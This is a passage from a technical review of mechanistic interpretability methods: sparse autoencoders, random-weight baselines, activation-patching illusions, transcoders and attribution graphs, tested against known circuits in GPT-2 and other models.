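The ordinary SAE needed roughly twice as many active latents as the others. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found some of these extra latents in one region of a map of decoder directions, which contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the SAE that preserved the output and later activations. Some of the 593 were interpretable. They had no obvious common theme, but they all pointed away from the direction of greatest variance in GPT-2's activations.

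That direction mainly marks the first token of a text. At every position after the first, the team replaced the activation's component along it with the component from a different text. GPT-2's predictions barely changed: the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, was only 0.01. None of the other 29 leading directions had so little effect. The ordinary SAE had reproduced this variation faithfully even though it had almost no effect on GPT-2's predictions. This is a close counterpart, in a real language model, to Chughtai and Bushnaq's ignored curve.

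However, preserving the output is not enough to identify the network's own units. SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned quite different latents when they started from different random weights, and later activations often differed from their usual values. The output can therefore stay nearly the same even when the network computes it differently. Penalising changes in later activations largely solved both problems, but required a few more active latents.

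In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) focused on the connections between latents. They trained one SAE on the input to a block of neurons and another on its output, with a penalty for each input latent that affects an output latent. For the Pythia models, this made the connections much sparser with only a small loss of reconstruction quality. The latents received about the same interpretability scores as those of ordinary SAEs, which were only slightly better aligned with the computation than expected by chance. Researchers therefore cannot tell from good interpretability scores alone whether the connections between latents are sparse or dense.

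Some methods that use more than one layer can still learn the wrong units. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers together. A commenter imagined a layer that only rotates the plane containing the ignored curve. The curve would exist before and after the rotation, so both methods could divide it into latents and match each segment with its rotated copy. The authors agreed that standard versions of these methods have much the same problems as SAEs, but considered them a step in the right direction.

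Bushnaq answered that the replies about later revision and added information largely concede the point. The post defines activation space interpretability as explaining the inputs and outputs of layers in isolation. If researchers need to know how the network uses an activation before they can find its features, decomposing the activation alone has not found them. The answer is fair under that definition, but the definition also makes the claim narrower than the title suggests. One critic realised only late in the discussion that the post was about decomposing single layers. The two sides disagreed more about how useful a dictionary is without downstream information than about whether to use that information.

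Studying a network's weights still requires looking at its activations. Another commenter on the post argued that nobody can judge the safety of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights might be safe for one kind of data and dangerous for another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that a weight matrix can have many decompositions, and uses features found in activations to choose among them.

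### Different descriptions for different purposes

A more fundamental reply is that no single description of a network in human terms is uniquely correct. The commenter who called the coloured-shapes question moot held this view, treating "red", "square" and "red square" as alternative translations of the network's own language. The commenter even thought that having a dictionary describe a computation at a different level from the network could be an advantage, since researchers can learn from both levels.

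The commenter had applied the same thinking to the layer that computes x². Five or ten latents might describe the calculation in pieces, but they would be active on the inputs for which the network needs x², and a researcher could still find x² itself downstream. The commenter tentatively doubted that such pieces would be numerous enough to overwhelm a dictionary.

The version with three neurons supports much of this reply. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the values of the latents for "near 1", "near 2" and "near 3", scaled so that each is 1 at its own number, the network's output is

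f₁ + 4f₂ + 9f₃

For every x between 0 and 3, this formula gives exactly the same output as the network, so a reader could use either description to predict the output.

The two descriptions give different answers when x = 4. The activation is then (4, 3, 2), and the network's output is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14. The latents for "near 1" and "near 2" are off, and the one for "near 3" has a value of 2, so the formula gives 18. The direction (1, 2, 2) still gives the right answer because it describes what the next step does with any activation, while the latents describe only the activations in the data. The unicorn shows the same difference in the network that draws animals. Which description to choose therefore depends partly on the purpose, but some descriptions remain correct under changes that make others fail.

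For some purposes, that difference hardly matters. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are especially valuable when researchers don't know which concepts to look for. Simpler methods have often done better at detecting concepts already named. But a classifier for "surprise" is little help to someone who hasn't yet thought that surprise might be why people click on headlines.

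In one application, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of text such as news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and turned them into hypotheses in plain language. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly. To test a hypothesis about surprise, for example, researchers can label the headlines for surprise without using the latent again. The test's result does not depend on whether the embedding model uses surprise as a unit of computation, or on whether the latent detects every surprising headline.

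Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite a study of how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model had planned the end of the second line. Here again, researchers got an idea from the dictionary that they might not have had otherwise. But planning is a claim about the model's computation, and the study's team tested it with interventions.

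*Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar case for curved representations. Goodfire accepts that straight lines are not the universal "atoms" of a network, but considers SAE latents useful for studying more complex shapes. Researchers can use several latents together to locate a curve and then investigate how the network uses it.

Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that latents without a clean causal relationship to a network's computation could mislead even someone who only wants to monitor the network. In the drawing network, a "giraffe" latent could detect requests for giraffes very well, but a safety team that wanted to know what else the network could draw would need the fifty attributes.

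## Random networks and patched subspaces: what readable latents and interventions can show

Researchers usually offer two kinds of evidence that a latent such as "giraffe" is real, namely that people can tell what it responds to and that changing it changes the network's output. They can test the first by looking for readable latents in an untrained network. The second is harder to test because an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

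### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its trained mean and variance;
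- the same, but with the trained token vectors, which represent the tokens as they enter the network, left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so "small" never entered the network the same way twice.

A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, and the score measured how well it could then use an explanation to tell whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding of a clear difference between a trained and a random one-layer transformer. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

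The latents themselves were less alike. In layer 12 of an untrained network, one latent was active on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches or sports shoes. In layer 20 of a network with random weights, another was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A reader can easily see that the examples for each latent share a token, but that token is all they have in common.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random networks latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. They caution that the spread does not directly measure how abstract a latent is, but it did distinguish trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability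 scores could not.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the scores, and the paper does not claim that SAEs miss what trained networks learn. It cites a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### How text passes through untrained layers

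Readable latents can appear in a random network because the text is already sparse. Any particular token is rare, and each occurrence enters the network as the same vector. If an activation x is a sum of features, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + f₃(Ww₃) + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the values f₁, f₂ and so on, so an SAE can find a "Stark" latent after it as well as before it.

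Real layers also contain non-linear steps, for which this argument isn't exact. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with a ReLU on three sparse features compressed into two dimensions. The features still formed separate arms in the output, with fewer points between them than in the input. In a larger test, the random network's outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely even when its inputs were pure noise. Untrained layers may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve what is in their inputs, and the team leaves open which effect matters more in random transformers.

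Consistent token vectors seem essential for readable latents. The control, which lacked them, produced hardly any despite its trained weights, whereas networks with random weights and consistent vectors produced many. Like the curve that a network doesn't use, the tokens are a pattern in the data that an SAE can find whether or not the network has learned to use it. Heap and colleagues accept that passing tokens along may itself be a simple computation, which the SAE describes correctly.

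*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these results as part of a wider pattern. It is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. In a randomised version of the language model BERT, a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy, even though the network had not learned to compute sentiment. The paper recommends comparing every finding with randomised versions of the same network, including versions with only some layers randomised.

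### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained networks but made part of the SAE random. In the version that did best, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, these SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also matched or outperformed fully trained SAEs on RAVEL, the benchmark for changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

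Even with the 0.8 limit, these SAEs could learn a great deal about which directions to use. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. For comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the team fixed the decoder directions completely, the variance explained by one type of SAE fell from 85% to 58%, and the RAVEL score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. When they fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

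Even so, 0.6 is a high score for random directions. The RAVEL test first learns which latents to copy from one city to another, and with 73,728 latents to choose from, a good selection can probably make up for poor directions. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the variables the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a case against SAEs.

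### How a patch can create its own pathway

Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers run a network on one input, copy some of its activations into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes accordingly. They can copy a whole layer or only the component along one direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find directions along which patching changes the output as if a chosen variable had changed.

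Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the network does not use. Their argument works in two dimensions. Suppose later steps use only an activation's vertical coordinate, which is zero on every normal input. Input A produces (1, 0) and input B produces (−1, 0), so the horizontal coordinate distinguishes the inputs but has no effect.

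Now patch from A into B along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. A's component along v is 0.71 and B's is −0.71. To match A, the patch adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1), to B's activation:

| What the patch copies from A into B | Resulting activation | Value that later steps read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The horizontal coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The vertical coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
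| The component along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. It turns a difference that doesn't affect the output into a vertical value that never occurs naturally. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1), so the output changes in the opposite direction, as expected if the diagonal carried the variable.

A network with three hidden neurons shows how patching a subspace can imitate a real pathway. The network maps an input x to h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third neuron seems to carry the signal. Replacing its value at x = 1 with its value at x = 5 gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5.

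### Mary, John and a layer that seems uninvolved

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed some milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 lies between these heads but seemed to contribute little.

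The team used DAS to find one direction in that block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much of GPT-2's lead for the correct name each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average:

| What the patch replaced | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
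| Only the part that later steps read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 14% |

For the residual stream, "later steps" means three of the heads that use the signal. The residual direction looks genuine because it still has an effect when the patch leaves out the part these heads ignore. The neuron direction loses most of its effect in the equivalent test, and replacing all the neurons' activations slightly helps GPT-2 choose the correct name. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect when the team gave the block random weights.

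There is a lot of room for such directions because the block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space therefore have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 XL, the team found similar directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They linked these patches to a method for editing facts in a model's weights. This link could explain why others had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

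### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*) accepted that such patches occur but rejected the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop DAS, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the word.

The reply applies the test from GPT-2 to the three-neuron network. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the change remains. The neuron that seemed to be the genuine route would therefore fail the test.

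That figure depends on leaving the second part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, the patch gives the full 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives the full 5 when its readable part is rescaled, because that part points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron keeps. Either way, the third neuron does no better than the illusory direction on this test in this network.

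Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a direction that describes the data well will often have a component that has no effect on later steps, and that this alone doesn't make the direction false. In the small network, the activations vary only along (1, 0, 1), and nothing requires that line to be perpendicular to the directions that don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues conceded in an appendix that the labels in the small network are artificial. If the axes are rotated, the mixed direction becomes the one that carries the signal. One could also describe the network in the two-dimensional example as having two variables, one along each diagonal, whose effects always cancel. The patch changes one of them and so reveals the other's effect.

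Makelov and colleagues have a different argument for calling the GPT-2 result an illusion. The same kind of direction should exist in almost any block of neurons that lies between two components exchanging a signal, even a random block. It would be surprising if all these blocks contained strong variables that cancelled almost perfectly. They acknowledge that they are assuming attention heads and blocks of neurons are meaningful parts of a network. The argument would be much weaker if researchers could freely mix activations from different components.

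Wu and colleagues also doubted the size of the effect. The patch on the neurons changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find any relevant structure. If a lead is tiny, a patch can remove half of it without changing the answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that removes half the lead still matters, because several components usually share a signal. The reply's objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

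### The best direction for reading and the best for changing

The three-neuron network also shows what a successful patch measures. Let w be the direction along which the network writes x, here (1, 0, 1), and r the direction that the output reads, here (0, 2, 1). A patch along a direction v of length one changes the output by

(x′ − x)(v·w)(v·r)

The first product measures how strongly v picks up the variable, and the second measures how strongly v affects the output. For the third neuron, both are 1. For the mixed direction, they are 0.71 and 1.41, which also multiply to 1. Infinitely many other directions give the same result.

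When activations contain unrelated variation, the best direction for reading a variable can be useless for changing the output. Suppose s is either 1 or −1, n is an unrelated quantity that is usually much larger, and the activation is (s + n, n). The next step adds the two coordinates to get s + 2n. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers s exactly, but moving the activation along the corresponding direction, (1, −1), raises one coordinate as much as it lowers the other, so the output stays the same.

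| Direction | What it does best | How researchers might find it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Reads s exactly, because n cancels | A linear probe |
| (1, 1) | Changes the output most for a given distance | The gradient |
| (1, 0) | Reproduces what happens when s changes | The difference between average activations |

Moving the activation along (1, −1) doesn't change the output, because one coordinate rises as much as the other falls. Reading along (1, 1) mostly recovers n. The best direction for reading a variable depends on what else varies in the data, and it can differ from the best direction for changing the output, which depends on the next step of the computation.

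An SAE allows for part of this difference by giving each latent an encoder direction for reading and a separate decoder direction for writing. Neither has to match the direction that later steps read. In a favourable case, all these directions may be close together. The residual-stream direction that DAS found in GPT-2 had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient for the later heads' attention, and both directions clearly separated sentences by the order of the names.

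### From influence to a unit

Later work has focused less on the word "illusion" and more on when such patches mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions produce activations unlike the network's normal ones. Some of these changes are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart.

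*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted pathways in language models and kept them inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through these pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units being active outside their normal range. This result is encouraging for patching, although the check could miss a pathway that combines many units, each within its normal range.

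The search for a match between an algorithm and a network's activations can also be too flexible, and a match is uninformative if the search could not have failed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) replaced the straight directions of DAS with complex non-linear maps and found nearly perfect matches, even in networks that could not do the task.

A successful patch shows that the patched values can influence the output in the tested setting. To show that the network normally uses those values, researchers need to know which components write to the patched direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues identified these components for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 and found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. A failed patch is harder to interpret because other pathways can take over when researchers disturb the main one.

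Even this evidence doesn't show that a direction is one unit. In the network that reads colour and shape separately, the sum of "red" and "triangle" would pass every check that the residual-stream direction passed, because earlier layers write both parts and later layers read both. To show that the sum combines two variables, researchers would have to change "red" while leaving "triangle" alone and see whether some later steps respond to one and not the other. Researchers tried this for facts about cities in GPT-2 with the edits that gave Tokyo the language of Paris, but the edits separated the facts only imperfectly.

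## Known computations: do dictionaries recover the steps a network takes?

Researchers can test a dictionary more strictly when they already know how a network does a task, or have built the network themselves. There is most reason to expect transcoders to pass such a test, because they predict a layer's output from its input instead of describing one activation. In a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Transcoders stand in for the MLPs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as sparse and interpretable as SAEs in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

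### Replacing a model's MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, the latents there have the values

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

and the reconstruction of the layer's MLP output adds up what the latents of layers 1, 2 and 3 write to it:

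ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here D₁₃ holds the vectors that layer 1's latents write to layer 3. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The team had left out prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident, so the remaining ones were fairly hard.

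### How an attribution graph is drawn

Errors build up when a transcoder replaces every MLP, so before studying a particular prompt, the team adds a correction to each layer that cancels the transcoder's error. The team also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model. A latent's input is then a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error corrections.

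An attribution graph has a node for each of these and for each likely output. The edge from latent s to latent t has the strength

(activation value of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how much the vectors that s writes contribute along t's encoder direction after they pass through the fixed attention patterns. If s has a value of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1 to t's input. The team then removes nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

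In one example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and from those latents to one for writing "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues say that such graphs describe "the steps a model used to produce an output", but they also write that "we cannot guarantee that the replacement model has learned the same mechanisms". The corrected model's outputs are identical to the original's, but this is no evidence for the graph, because the error corrections would make the outputs match whatever the latents were.

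The team therefore tested the graphs by changing latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of turning the first one off. When the team made the same changes in the corrected model and the original, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs also leave out how attention patterns arise. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct option but didn't show how the model had picked that option.

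### An absolute value by another method

Two programs can sort a list correctly by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that a transcoder can likewise match a layer's output by a method the layer doesn't use. The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When the inputs were sparse random lists, transcoders recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned a latent that was active on p and wrote p as its output, although the layer itself does nothing special with p. The latents for the first three numbers also changed, so that they were off on p.

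A simplified version with three numbers shows why a sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose one latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). The latent for the first number computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and writes only to the first output. The other two numbers have similar latents.

| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Transcoder latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
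| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

On (1, 1, 1), a faithful transcoder needs three active latents, while this transcoder needs only one. If that input is common enough, the lower sparsity penalty outweighs the errors on rarer inputs such as (1, 1, 0). Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p was repeated multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

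The two methods also respond differently to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 while the other two numbers stay at 1, the layer's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder's becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian is the matrix of all such responses, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. Olah's remedy adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

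In the toy model, this removed the latent for p, though the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents the work as preliminary and sees two difficulties with the remedy. A transcoder might match the right Jacobian by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match also may not be desirable if the layer uses superposition, since a feature spread over ten neurons might produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones that reflect the neurons' other uses.

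Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder that splits a circle into many latents makes a computation harder to understand, but the description can still be accurate. Olah is more worried about transcoders that describe the wrong mechanism, since they may mislead researchers about what the network does on new inputs. Single-layer transcoders at least have to match the network again after every layer, which limits how far their method can differ from the network's.

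### When a transcoder skips a layer

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because an early latent can write the results of later layers directly, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. The penalty on each latent depends on its activation value and the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer has a combined length of 1. Writing a second vector of length 1 to another layer raises this only to √2, about 1.41, whereas a separate latent in that layer would add another 1.

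*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy two-layer network, that a dictionary can miss a step the network takes. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents worked like a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers kept both steps.

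Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case of this in their 18-layer model. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits a process in which Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent and the two kinds then reinforce each other. If the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

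*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a model's weights instead, describes a useful way to check whether replacements reproduce what each MLP does. If they do, they should perform about as well on activations that contain errors from earlier replacements as on the original model's activations.

### Which year comes after 1711?

GPT-2 Small is a test case from trained language models. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out much of how it does this. Attention heads in layers 5 to 8 carry information about the start year, and certain MLP neurons then raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. The boundary between the years these neurons raise and the years they lower moves with the start year.

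Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover this with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder had 589,824 latents, with 79 active on average, and its replacement model achieved 59% token accuracy. Goodfire drew the graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the latents with the strongest effects on the ten most likely outputs. It then varied the start year and measured which endings each latent promoted:

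| Start years on which the latent has an effect | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|
| Most, with little difference between them | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| Most, with little difference between them | Above about 15 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

The transcoder's latents were relevant and often easy to interpret, and finding them didn't require the laborious experiments of the original study. The first latent in the table was active before later dates in ordinary text, including one in Roman numerals. But it doesn't compare two years, since it promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. The latents limited to a few start years look more like entries in a lookup table. Broad and narrow latents together could still give the right scores for every start year, so the differences from the known neurons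 don't mean the transcoder's outputs are wrong.

Goodfire's method of choosing latents seriously weakens the comparison. It used a single sentence, which favours latents that respond to 11, whereas Hanna and colleagues chose neurons using many sentences. Goodfire also measured each latent's direct effect on the output separately, which misses interactions between latents. It suggests that selecting latents over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

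The latent that promotes even numbers after odd years was also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests it serves as "a computational primitive for oppositional reasoning". The evidence is the latent's activity on text and its direct effect on the scores for each year. Neither shows that GPT-2 uses a single unit for both parity and opposites.

### Two names and their order

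*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses the unfinished sentences about Mary and John, another task with a known circuit. To complete them, GPT-2 relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and their order.

The team computed a reference feature for each value of each attribute. The feature for "the single name is Mary", for example, is the average activation on sentences where this is true minus the average over all sentences. The team then approximated each activation as

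overall average + single-name feature + repeated-name feature + order feature

These features may well be the units GPT-2 uses. When the team broke down the attention scores into interactions between pairs of features, most interactions were close to zero, and the exceptions were those expected from the known circuit.

An SAE need not learn the same features to be useful, so the team also tested whether its latents could change one attribute at a time. It removed one or two latents and added others, with at most two changes in total in the main test. It then checked whether GPT-2 made the same prediction as when it received the activation from a sentence with that attribute changed. An SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing everything at once, so the team also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Among SAEs trained on sentences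 from the task, standard L1 SAEs did much worse than the reference features. TopK SAEs came close to the reference features, especially when the team chose latents by how well they produced the desired activation instead of by their labels. Standard SAEs trained on general text did worse than both.

In a smaller test on the greater-than task, swapping as few as two latents made the network give the prediction expected for a different start year 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. SAE latents can therefore control a known variable well even when individual latents don't match it.

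The team also found two ways the dictionaries differed from the known variables. The first, occlusion, appeared in an attention head in layer 10. The vector that helps determine where this head attends contains both the single name and the repeated name, and removing either from it changed GPT-2's lead for the correct answer by about 0.5. Yet at the best setting, SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the single names and only 10% of the repeated ones.

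The features for the repeated names were slightly smaller, and the SAE's loss magnifies such differences. If a feature of size m has its own latent with value f, the loss on an input that contains only this feature is (m − f)² + λf. The best value is f = m − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (m − λ/2)² compared with having no latent. With λ = 1, the loss falls by 0.25 for a feature of size 1 but only 0.09 for one of size 0.8. Makelov and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the single-name features in the activations, after which the SAEs found more of the repeated names. The dictionary had left out a variable because it was small, even though GPT-2 relied on it about as much as on the larger one.

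The second departure, over-splitting, affected the order of the names. This attribute has only two values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences that had the same order and nothing else obvious in common. SAEs trained with different seeds or data found similar latents more often than expected by chance, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. The team reproduced the effect with activations drawn from two round clouds of points. With enough latents, an SAE that splits each cloud can reach a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, even with unlimited data. Splitting may be a sensible way to describe the activations sparsely, as the team cautions, but the known circuit uses the order as one variable with two values.

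### Transcoders that copy neurons

Transcoders match a layer's own neurons more closely than SAEs do in a language model built to allow the comparison. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at once. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder of the same size and sparsity on one layer. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

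That is a clear advantage for the transcoder, but a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder didn't recover the layer's parts accurately, even though it left only 1% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained and the layer had exactly the form that a transcoder assumes.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for ordinary models. Many latents were near-copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to similar directions. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations.

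The copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the MLPs' Jacobians. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with only the copies and about 0.05 with only the other latents. Copies were more likely than other latents to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder with a new random seed.

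The transcoders did recover a known mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found to be responsible for addition. In three transcoders, most of the latents that wrote to the relevant directions were copies of these neurons rather than new units. Removing the copies' contributions cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only each MLP's most active neurons and trained a small correction to their combined output. This preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better on both measures, but they compared them with the most active neurons without a correction. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve its reconstruction without helping to explain the model's behaviour.

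The case against the other latents is incomplete. Transcoders had latents for many specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out, and in one case they combined two to four neurons into a clearer latent for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the models represent these concepts. The Jacobian test also covers only small changes to the input, and if Olah is right about superposition, even a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly.

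### Connections that the model would be better without

A graph with the right nodes can still have misleading edges. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give an example from a one-layer language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The token "IN" promotes "utions" more strongly than any other next token through the direct path from input to output, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

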